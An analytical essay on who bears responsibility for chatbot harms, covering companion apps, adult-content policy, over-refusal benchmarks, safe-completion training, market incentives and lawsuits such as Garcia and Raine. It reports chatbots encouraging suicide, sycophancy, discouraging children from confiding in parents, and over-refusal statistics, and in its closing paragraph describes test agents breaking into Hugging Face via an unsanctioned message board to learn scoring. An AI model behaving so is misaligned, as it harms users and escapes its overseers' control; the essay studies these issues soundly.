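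Some people saw signs of a troubling dependence when Replika began charging for erotic messages. Distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the company's model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. The model, which OpenAI hadn't trained to provide therapy, sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance.

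OpenAI staff debated in memos and on Slack whether to let Replika use the company's technology. Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content". Krueger later said that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

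Neither side's argument refutes the other's. The users who said they needed their companions were adults describing their own interests, and taking the companions away would have hurt them too. But they discovered how much they depended on the app only when its owner began charging for part of it, which is a poor position from which to choose freely. Krueger's tests also found a problem that the ban on adult content didn't address. A model that gives detailed guidance to someone with suicidal thoughts is dangerous whether or not it also flirts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, but the OpenAI staff they name in this episode worked on safety and policy research, so their account gives the other camp's reasons only in a clause.

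### OpenAI's later position on adult content

OpenAI gradually moved towards the side that favoured user freedom, which had lost earlier. In February 2025 it expanded its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, and wrote that AI should let people explore, debate and create "without arbitrary restrictions". The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported that the company was considering looser rules for adults.

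By September Altman was summing this up as "Treat our adult users like adults", a slogan he said the company used internally. ChatGPT wouldn't flirt much by default, but it should flirt if an adult asks for that. It shouldn't give instructions for suicide by default, but it should help an adult write a story in which a character dies by suicide. In October he announced that verified adults would soon be able to generate erotica (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*). In a post quoted by Futurism, he made exceptions for harm to others and for users in a mental health crisis.

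The plan went badly. OpenAI first scheduled "adult mode" for December 2025, then for early 2026, and in March 2026 shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which relies on reporting by the Financial Times, describes several reasons:

- When engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios, such as incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.
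- OpenAI's advisers warned that explicit conversations could lead to unhealthy emotional attachments.
- The system for estimating users' ages had an error rate of about 10%.
- Some investors saw little money in the feature and a large risk to the company's reputation.

Only the advisers' warning directly contradicts the idea that adults may take their own risks. The others concern illegal material, children and money, so someone who believes firmly in adult freedom could have made the same decision.

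Adult mode still had no release date in September 2026, as Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported, and ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotica. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, contain no general ban on sexual content for adults, but they ban sexual violence, intimate content made without consent, any sexualisation of minors, and exposing minors to sexual material. None of the changes listed in OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) concerns adult content.

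A usage policy covers only what people may do with a model and doesn't oblige the model to write anything. *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, reports that ChatGPT said it would never allow explicit content. That is poor evidence of OpenAI's plans, since a chatbot may have no information about them. But the policy and the product do differ, and an adult writer who reads the rules carefully can still get a refusal.

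OpenAI's most considered statement on paternalism is in the Model Spec of October 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages saying that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is substituting its own judgment for theirs. If a user wants to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess that they will regret it as a decision they have already made. Mill would probably have approved, since the model warns the user and leaves the choice with them.

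### Over-refusal as a harm

Over-refusal provides the most measurable evidence for adult freedom. A nurse who can't get a dosage explained loses time, and an abuse survivor who is refused help describing what happened may feel accused. Such harms rarely make the news or lead to a lawsuit, because the user gives up and goes elsewhere. A company that is often blamed for bad answers but seldom for refusals has a reason to make its model too cautious.

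Researchers test for over-refusal with harmless requests that look dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early test set, has 250 safe prompts such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe prompts alone. The researchers counted how often each model complied, refused, or partly refused. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused more than a third of the safe prompts.

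Cui, Chiang and colleagues made a much larger set of 80,000 prompts for *OR-Bench* (2024). They had a language model write harmful requests and rewrite them as harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then used other models to filter out any that were still unsafe. Models that refused a larger share of toxic requests also tended to refuse a larger share of harmless ones, so part of their apparent safety came from refusing more often in general.

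Companies have since reported large improvements. In *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025), Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 45% fewer unnecessary refusals. That model is now several generations old, and the figure is hard to interpret because the page doesn't give the starting rate. A 45% cut could take refusals from 20% to 11%, or from 2% to 1.1%. Anthropic's May 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is more informative. It shows that both models refused fewer than one in 200 harmless requests. In February 2026, the company said that Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest over-refusal rate of any of its recent models.

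These numbers come from prompts that Anthropic chose, so they can't be compared directly with another company's. The average can also be low while the rate is high in the areas where people disagree most about what is harmless. Refusing to write erotica for adults wouldn't count as over-refusal if the company writing the test regarded it as off limits.

Some over-refusal is also deliberate. In autumn 2026 OpenAI restricted what ChatGPT tells teenagers about firearms, even where the question "appears harmless" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*). A sixteen-year-old who hunts with her parents will lose some useful answers. OpenAI evidently thinks the restriction is worth that loss, and the choice is defensible for that age group, but the loss should still count against it.

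### Training that judges the answer

Older safety training taught models to either answer a request or refuse it. This works for obvious cases but handles *dual-use* questions badly, since they can serve both innocent and harmful purposes. Someone asking for the electrical details needed to set off a firework could be a display technician or a person building a bomb. The model must either answer in full or refuse entirely, based on a guess about the person's purpose.

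OpenAI changed its method with GPT-5 in August 2025, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explained it in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). In *safe-completion training*, the model learns to give the most helpful answer it can within the limits of a safety policy. During reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scores on its own responses, each response gets one score for safety and another for helpfulness. The training program multiplies the two to produce the reward. For the firework question, the scores might look like this (the numbers are invented):

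| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact current, wiring and parts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| General principles, what to look for in the manufacturer's manual, and licensing advice | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a dangerous answer can't score well, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but also scores poorly, so the model learns to look for something useful it can offer. The researchers found that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful on dual-use questions than o3, an earlier OpenAI model trained to refuse. GPT-5's remaining mistakes also tended to be less severe.

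This makes users' intentions matter somewhat less. The model no longer needs to decide whether the technician is lying, and the technician gets a partial answer instead of a refusal. But the company still decides which details to leave out, so an adult who wants the full answer and accepts the risk may still feel patronised. The method works better for dangers that lie in particular facts, such as a voltage or a dose, than for dependence on a companion, which may build up over months of conversation even though each message, taken alone, would get a perfect safety score.

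### Children and people in crisis

Mill explicitly excluded children from his principle, and hardly anyone in this debate disagrees, but it is hard to tell which users are children. OpenAI estimates age from how people use ChatGPT and, when in doubt, treats the user as under 18. With an error rate of around 10%, it can't restrict fewer adults without missing more teenagers. It may also ask for ID in some cases, which Altman admitted was "a privacy compromise for adults". Protecting children therefore means giving up some of the adult freedom and privacy that this argument is meant to defend.

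Age-based safeguards don't always protect children either. In August 2026, OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers and enrolled every under-18 it could detect (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In October, the children's media group Common Sense Media tested it and found that its guardrails weren't working as promised (Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026). An earlier Common Sense Media survey found that 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly (cited in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Friend or Tool?*, 2025).

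An adult in crisis is a harder case, because they have the same rights as any other adult. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back without violating his liberty, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. Joel Feinberg later developed this idea into soft paternalism, which allows interference when a choice isn't really voluntary, for example because the person is deluded or badly misinformed. Someone who stops taking their medication during a manic episode may not be choosing freely either.

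Altman's exception for users in crisis is consistent with adult freedom, but it depends on noticing the crisis, which can develop slowly during the conversations that OpenAI is trying not to supervise. The company has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations, when a vulnerable person may need them most. Putting the responsibility on the user can look harsh in these cases. The parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. The company replied that his misuse of the product had contributed to his death.

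### Third parties and engineered choices

The argument from adult freedom does not cover people who never chose the risk. Someone whose ex-partner uses an image generator to make fake nude pictures of her has not accepted any terms of service, and Mill's principle allows interference to prevent this kind of harm. The tool argument still applies, because the ex-partner is the main wrongdoer. But if he is anonymous or has no money, blaming him alone leaves her without a remedy, even where the company could have blocked the picture at little expense.

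This view is weakest when the product influences the choice for which the company then holds the user responsible. Mill wanted adults to be free to gamble, but he was unsure what to do about people who make a living by encouraging others in their vices, such as the keepers of gambling houses, because their advice isn't disinterested. A chatbot can also flatter people and urge them to keep talking, as GPT-4o did after an April 2025 update that OpenAI withdrew within days. The NYU Stern center argues that companies that shape their bots' voices in this way can't easily claim to be mere conduits for what others write.

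In the newsletter essay *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that the teen version proves OpenAI knows which features are harmful, can switch them off, and leaves them on for adults because they are profitable. This goes too far as a general argument, since many things, such as wine, are fine for adults but bad for teenagers. It is more convincing for some features, such as suggesting personal feelings for the user, which the teen version is not allowed to do. Unlike an adult who knowingly orders wine, one who grows attached to a chatbot because it seems to love them may be acting on a false belief that the product gave them.

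Letting people choose how a chatbot behaves strengthens the case for user responsibility to some extent. Since late 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to pick a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". Someone who picks the friendly one after a clear explanation of its effects bears more responsibility for the result than someone who got it by default. OpenAI's usage policies already forbid customers to use its services to manipulate people or "exploit people's vulnerabilities". A company that wants to hold adults responsible for their choices should at least apply that rule to its own product design.

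## The case for leaving it to reputation and competition

Some people think companies will protect users without being required to, because harming customers is bad for business. If a chatbot gives a bank's customers wrong answers about overdraft fees, the bank can switch to another supplier. Individual users can leave, business clients can refuse to sign without guarantees, and investors may pay less for shares in a company that looks likely to face a scandal. A company can also correct its product much faster than a legislature can pass a law. OpenAI, for example, took only days to withdraw an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

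### Friedman on profit

In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), the economist Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of profit as a company's proper aim. He argued that a corporate executive works for the company's owners and should usually make them as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". An executive who spends more on a social cause than law and custom require is, in his view, in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees and deciding alone how to spend the proceeds. Friedman thought such taxing and spending was a job for governments, which answer to voters.

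On this account, a developer should pay for safety work when law or custom requires it, or when the work pays for itself. Friedman gives the example of a large employer in a small town, which may gain from spending on local amenities because they help it attract good workers. Managers like to call such spending social responsibility, which also earns them some goodwill. Friedman called that "hypocritical window dressing", but said he couldn't get very indignant about it.

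Business ethicists call this an *instrumental* argument. In 1995 Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston distinguished the instrumental claim that companies do better when they look after their stakeholders (everyone with an interest in what the company does) from the moral claim that stakeholders' interests matter in themselves. Friedman could accept the instrumental claim wherever it is true. Boise State University's *Who is Milton Friedman*, a textbook chapter, suggests that people may exaggerate the contrast between him and stakeholder theory.

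Two of Friedman's points complicate this case, though. He rejected the argument that business should tackle social problems because politics is too slow, seeing it as a way of getting around the voters. That objection allows a company to fix its own product quickly because customers want it fixed, but it rules out treating companies as a faster kind of government. He also warned that customers may desert a scrupulous company for a less scrupulous one. If people prefer a chatbot that flatters them, competition will hurt the company that makes an honest one.

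### The business case in the AI industry

Several AI executives have made the instrumental argument. At the TED conference in April 2025, Sam Altman said that "a good product is a safe product" (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025). He was talking about agents, and reasoned that nobody will use one if they think it might empty their bank account. Clatterbuck and colleagues likewise think developers are "doomed to fail" if consumers find their agents unreliable or dangerous.

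In WIRED's *Anthropic's Daniela Amodei Believes the Market Will Reward Safe AI*, Anthropic's president says that no customer asks for a less safe product, and compares her company's openness about its models' faults to a carmaker publishing crash tests. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, hopes that competition can become a race to the top. He told an interviewer that Anthropic published its safety policy partly to encourage other companies to follow (Fortune, August 2025).

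The best evidence for the business case comes from corporate clients. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quotes Dario Amodei as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". Kahn also reports a Salesforce manager's account that the firm's customers, especially in finance and health care, pushed it towards Anthropic because they felt Anthropic's model was more secure. Google has promised to take on the legal risk if a business faces a copyright claim for using its Duet AI tool. Clatterbuck and colleagues praise this promise for making clear who is responsible for what.

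This shows that some clients will choose a supplier partly on safety, but they may mean something different by "safety" than a worried parent does. A bank wants a model that follows instructions, protects its confidential information and doesn't insult its customers. Kahn also reports that Claude won business customers largely because it did their work better, particularly coding. Finance and health care are heavily regulated, so regulation may have caused some of the demand that Salesforce noticed.

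Investors also have reasons to care. In October 2026 Anthropic filed a prospectus to sell shares to the public, and about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks to the business, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. These risks include customers using its models for phishing, malware and attacks on infrastructure. Investors who read about them can demand a lower share price or decide not to buy. Some of OpenAI's investors objected to the reputational risk of "adult mode" before the company shelved it.

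None of these executives, who make the business case most prominently, proposes to rely on the market alone. At TED, Altman wanted external safety testing for very advanced models. Fortune reported in November 2025 that Dario Amodei was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making decisions about AI and wanted more regulation. While at OpenAI, he had worried that market incentives could undermine safety, according to TIME's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*.

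### Four conditions

An economist might say that a company takes the right amount of care if it keeps spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar's worth of harm. A company that cares only about profit will do this if harming people costs it about as much as it costs them. For reputation and competition to have that effect by themselves, four things need to be true:

1. The harm is visible. Somebody notices it and realises that the product had something to do with it.
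2. People trace it to the right company, and not to a competitor or to "AI" in general.
3. The victims are customers, so the company loses revenue when they lose trust.
4. Customers can leave, and there is a safer product for them to go to.

Reputation and competition can give a company too little reason to prevent a fault even when each of the four conditions mostly holds. Suppose a fault does $1 million of harm a year and would cost $400,000 a year to prevent, so preventing it is clearly worthwhile. Suppose also that each condition holds for 70% of the harm, independently of the others, and that the company loses a dollar of business for each dollar of harm that meets all four. It then loses 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 of the million, or about $240,000 a year, and saves money by leaving the fault alone.

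In practice, a company's reputational losses don't always match the harm it causes. One vivid incident can cost it far more than the harm done, and customers sometimes leave because of what happened to a stranger. A company may therefore spend too much on preventing dramatic faults and too little on mundane ones, even if its total safety budget looks about right.

### Harm that nobody sees or traces

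Psychological harm is usually slower and more private than a wrong overdraft fee, which shows up on a bank statement. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening for eight months may gradually stop calling his friends. They notice that he has gone quiet but can't see the conversations. He may feel that the chatbot is the only thing keeping him going, and nobody knows how he would have been without it.

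*Navigating Trust and Safety in the World of Generative AI*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by two trust and safety executives, says that even specialists find such harm difficult to measure because it depends on culture, interpretation and context. It adds that the work of preventing harm has typically been invisible. This work is hard for customers to reward, because a company that prevents a rare disaster by spending heavily has the same clean record as one that was merely lucky.

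A company can also wrongly conclude that a product is harmless because it has seen no evidence of harm. Altman told the TED audience that OpenAI had loosened the limits on its image generator because users wanted more freedom and "we couldn't point to real world harm". That is a good reason only if the company has looked carefully for harm.

Defenders of the market can reply that companies could publish better information. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that the developer of a travel agent program should report how many flights its users missed and how often they overpaid. But their model is the American retirement plan, whose operators are required by federal law to show savers each investment's returns over one, five and ten years next to a benchmark.

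Crash tests are a better example for the market side. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, crashes cars and publishes the ratings without a government mandate. AI insurers might do something similar. But car insurers care about crashes because they pay for them, and they pay partly because courts hold drivers liable, so this private scheme also depends on law. A similar scheme for AI may also not work for the largest risks. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

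Once people notice a harm, they still have to connect it with the company that could have prevented it. Someone hurt by a wellness app will probably blame the app, because they may not know whose model it runs on. The developer can then keep its good name while several small deployers lose theirs. A scandal that lowers public trust in all chatbots reduces the reward for being careful, but it also gives companies a reason to press each other to improve.

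### Victims who aren't customers

The market argument is weakest for misuse, because the customer is often the person doing the harm. A fraudster who pays $20 a month for a chatbot to write scam emails is satisfied with the product. His victims have no subscription to cancel, and the company loses revenue if it closes his account.

Friedman's own principles count against leaving harm to outsiders to the market. He defended markets because everyone in a voluntary exchange benefits or can stay out of it, but the target of a scam email never had the chance to stay out. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he accepted that "neighborhood effects", meaning harms to outsiders who can't practically be compensated, can justify government action. A consistent follower of Friedman could therefore leave a chatbot's tone to competition but still want laws about fraud.

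A company may care about outsiders because its customers do. A hospital might not want to buy from a company known for helping blackmailers. But this protects victims only when the hospital learns what happened and cares enough to switch to another company.

The same limitation applies to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little there about the risks to everyone else, and argues that AI needs a second prospectus. The complaint is slightly unfair, because the filing's legal purpose is to inform investors, but it does identify what investors have reason to look for. A phishing campaign matters to them only as far as it might lead to lawsuits, lost clients or new rules.

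Anthropic has tried to address this through its legal form. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Friedman would have had less reason to object than one might expect, since he accepted that owners may set up a corporation for something other than profit, and anyone buying these shares can read the terms. But if a company protects outsiders because its charter requires it to, that isn't evidence that competition would have protected them.

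### Customers who stay

Business clients can often leave easily. Kahn reports that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, switched to Claude for some of its office software because Claude was better at spreadsheets and presentations, and that the design company Figma uses models from three developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 partly because people disliked several of its models and a rival's was impressive. This competition is real, but customers in these examples were responding to quality rather than safety.

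Individual users have more to lose by leaving. At TED, Altman described a memory feature that would let ChatGPT get to know someone "over the course of your lifetime", and predicted that people would stick with the product. The feature may well be useful, but it also means that anyone who switches has to start again with a chatbot that knows nothing about them.

Attachment makes leaving harder still. The Replika users who said they needed their companions were unlikely to look for a safer one. The users such a product harms most may also be its most loyal, and a company that tracks cancellations would then mistake harm for satisfaction. Dario Amodei told Kahn that consumer companies tend to end up selling their users' attention to advertisers, which gives them an incentive to make products addictive. He was contrasting them with his own company, which sells mainly to businesses, but he is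 probably right about the incentive.

Even a user who wants to leave needs a safer product to switch to. In *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, Mills (2026) reports that Anthropic expects its success to depend largely on having the best models, and that the company admits their capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz interprets the same IPO filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does. A company in that position may sincerely prefer more caution but still not offer customers a safer product.

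Restraint can damage a company's reputation too. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. According to Nolan, the company warns that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends, and that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. These customers would be reacting to a political fight rather than an injury.

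### Hiding harm instead of preventing it

A company that fears scandal can prevent the harm or keep people from hearing about it. If a proper repair costs $5 million and a confidential settlement costs $500,000, a company concerned only with its reputation has reason to settle. It can also decline to study a problem, since an internal report might leak. Friedman's rules forbid "deception or fraud", which rules out lying to customers but not failing to look for a problem.

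The usual reply is that a cover-up, once exposed, does a company more harm than the original fault. This does deter companies, but only in proportion to the chance of exposure, which is low for private conversations that only the company can examine. Some companies do volunteer bad news. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. But the disclosure appeared in a share prospectus, where leaving out important facts can make a company liable to investors, so it is weak evidence of what reputation alone would lead companies to disclose.

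### Duty and reputation as motives

Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child who wouldn't know better, because honesty is good for business. The child gets a fair deal, but the shopkeeper hasn't acted from duty. His motive makes no practical difference to most customers on most days, but it starts to matter when cheating would be more profitable.

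Imagine a company with a popular companion app. After the company changes the app's default personality, an analyst finds from conversation summaries that about 2,000 widowed users have largely stopped seeing their friends. These users love the app and keep renewing their subscriptions. Nobody outside the company has the data, and changing the personality back would lose subscriptions. In the same week, a screenshot of the app insulting a famous footballer is widely reported. The company has one team of engineers free for the next month.

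If the company is acting to protect its reputation, it should assign the team to the insults, because repairing the personality would cost money and might draw attention to a problem nobody has noticed. If it is acting from duty, it should help the widowed users first, because they are suffering much more than the footballer, the company's own change contributed to their suffering, and only the company can see it. It should probably also tell them about the problem.

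A decent company will usually care about both its users and its reputation, and the concern for reputation can help staff who want to protect users get funding. But managers who justify safety work only by its effect on the company's image will have no answer when somebody asks why the widowed users should come first.

### What would vindicate the market

The strongest support for relying on reputation would come from harms that never became public. If internal records showed that companies fixed these about as quickly as equally serious harms reported in the press, then fear of scandal would be making companies more careful in general. Investigators would need access to those records because outsiders don't know about these harms.

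The case would also be stronger if customers moved towards products with lower measured rates of harm when price and ability were similar. The shift would have to include ordinary consumers and lightly regulated businesses, not just banks and hospitals. Companies would also have to reduce fraud and abuse against outsiders about as much as harm to paying users, and do so in countries where victims have little chance of winning a lawsuit. Strong sales at a company that advertises its safety wouldn't be enough, because customers may have chosen its product for other reasons, such as help with coding.

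## The case for enforcement by courts and regulators

Companies own the internal records that could show whether reputation protects users, and they decide what to record. People who favour legal enforcement object to this because a company that assesses the harm done by its own product has a financial interest in the answer. They argue that an outside body should be able to demand the evidence and make the company pay or change.

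### Companies as their own judges

Tim Marple worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs Maiden Labs, a nonprofit that looks for AI risks. In *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), he said that the only people examining safety systems "are the same people who make money from it". He was commenting on lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and contrasted self-regulation with a legal duty to report violent threats. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "completely untrue" that the staff who make such decisions don't prioritise safety.

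Marple's argument holds even if Kwon is right about the staff. Suppose a friendlier personality raises subscriptions by 4%, and the share of users who show signs of dependence rises from 0.10% to 0.15%. Somebody has to decide whether the increase in dependence is real and whether it justifies giving up the extra subscriptions. An honest manager whose budget depends on subscriptions may sincerely want another six months of data, and the harm can continue during that time.

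Outsiders have interests too. Plaintiffs' lawyers often work for a share of the damages, and most state attorneys general have to win elections. Neither group knows the product as well as its engineers do. So the argument supports giving outsiders a say and access to the evidence, but not taking safety work away from the company.

### What a claimant has to prove

American law offers several routes to holding a company responsible. In outline, and ignoring differences between states, they work like this:

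| Route | Harm it mainly covers | What the claimant must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Death, injury, damage to property | The company owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the harm |
| Strict product liability | Death, injury, damage to property | The item is a product, it had a defect, and the defect caused the harm, however careful the company was |
| Failure to warn | Death, injury, damage to property | The company didn't adequately warn of a danger, and a warning would have prevented the harm |
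| Consumer protection | Being misled or treated unfairly | The company did something deceptive or unfair and, in a private lawsuit, this caused a loss |

The best-known test of these routes concerns Sewell Setzer III, who began using Character.AI at 14. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleges that he became attached to a chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character, and that he killed himself in February 2024 moments after messaging it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a federal court in Florida decided which of her claims could go ahead. A judge at that stage has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true, so the ruling doesn't establish what happened.

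On negligence, the company argued that it had no special relationship with Setzer and therefore no duty to protect him from himself. A hospital has such a duty because it has custody of its patients, and Garcia conceded that the company never had custody of her son. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general, foreseeable risk to others, if they can control that risk. Judge Anne Conway found that Garcia had alleged enough about both the risk and the company's control over it. The moral case for a company's duty also rests mainly on foreseeable risk and control.

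The product liability dispute was about whether a chatbot is a product. The company called it a service, and courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products. Conway treated Character.AI as a product where Garcia complained about its design, such as the lack of age checks or the characters' human mannerisms (they would stutter, or write "Uhm"), but not where she complained about the ideas it expressed. Conway drew on an earlier case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. The distinction is clearer for Lyft, because its distracting screen had nothing to do with ideas, while a chatbot's warmth consists largely of words.

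A failure-to-warn claim succeeds only if a warning would have made a difference. A claimant who ignored the label, or who already knew of the danger, will lose. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known about its dangers, and that was enough for the claim to proceed. Her consumer protection claim also proceeded, based on her allegation that the characters insisted they were real people and that her son believed it.

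One of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, failed. Under Florida law, such a claim typically requires offensive physical contact, and the conduct had to target her or happen in her presence. Courts are cautious about claims based on distress alone. The widowed users in the earlier example, who stopped seeing their friends after a companion app changed its personality, would struggle to win most of these kinds of claims, because they have no physical injury and perhaps nobody lied to them.

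A ruling at this stage can settle little, as Google's position shows. Garcia argued that Google knew of the danger because its employees had raised concerns in 2021 about an earlier model that the founders built there. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's law blog, points out that the court couldn't consider evidence of anything Google had done since to correct the problem.

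No jury weighed that evidence, because in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court dismissed her case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The terms are largely secret, according to *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers* (Rinkerman, 2026). By then Character.AI had barred under-18s from open-ended chat. The lawsuits probably contributed to that decision, though the company was also facing bad publicity and new legislation.

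### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT advised their son on methods of suicide and offered to help him write a note, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*). It also blamed his misuse of the product. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quoted "selective portions of his chats" that needed more context.

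The hundred referrals could help either side. They suggest that a safeguard was working, but also that the system repeatedly detected danger and continued the conversation. A jury would need to see what ChatGPT wrote between the referrals.

A jury may not see that for some time. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California granted a petition to coordinate Raine's case with eleven others, under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, and paused them all until a judge could take over. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, was still filing new cases that it expected to join the proceeding.

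The petition for coordination criticises ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, sycophancy and round-the-clock availability, which the plaintiffs say foster dependence. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains why these are difficult to treat as design defects. Plaintiffs often have to describe a safer design the company could have used, which is hard when no programmer wrote the harmful sentences and there is no line of code to correct. OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", which would take it outside product liability.

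The plaintiffs could still win even if no line of code is faulty. OpenAI chose to add a memory feature, and it can measure how often two versions of a model encourage a suicidal user. If one version does so half as often and is otherwise about as useful, it is a safer alternative, even if nobody can explain why it writes each sentence.

Other plaintiffs are trying different legal theories. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of "negligent entrustment", a doctrine normally used against people who hand a dangerous object to someone unfit to have it. OpenAI replied that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence when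 it drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their theory would hold a chatbot to a doctor's standards when it acts like a doctor.

### The states' lawsuits

State attorneys general can sue on the public's behalf, so they don't have to wait for a bereaved family to find a lawyer. In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accused the company and Sam Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for children, without warning that it could be dangerous. Bond reports that Florida's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over the university shooting.

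Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. The eight states filed separately but share the same counsel, and their complaints have long passages in common (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The suits are therefore closer to a single argument repeated in eight courts than to independent assessments of the evidence.

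The states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety while its products were harming people. They say the company created a false impression of safety through its app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and a nonprofit status it has largely abandoned. The harms they allege range from encouraging suicide to giving poor tax advice. According to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encouraged children to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from telling their parents. OpenAI responded by pointing to its safeguards, which it says it continues to strengthen. The courts have yet to rule on the allegations.

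A deception claim avoids much of the argument about what caused a particular death. The state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew or could support, and it can usually seek penalties without showing that any customer was injured. This makes consumer protection law a good way to deal with a company that invites more trust than it deserves. But the law punishes the claim of safety more directly than the danger itself, so a company could make itself harder to sue by deleting the word "safe" from its website and releasing the same model.

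### California and the Hugging Face break-in

California's suit concerns a different kind of harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

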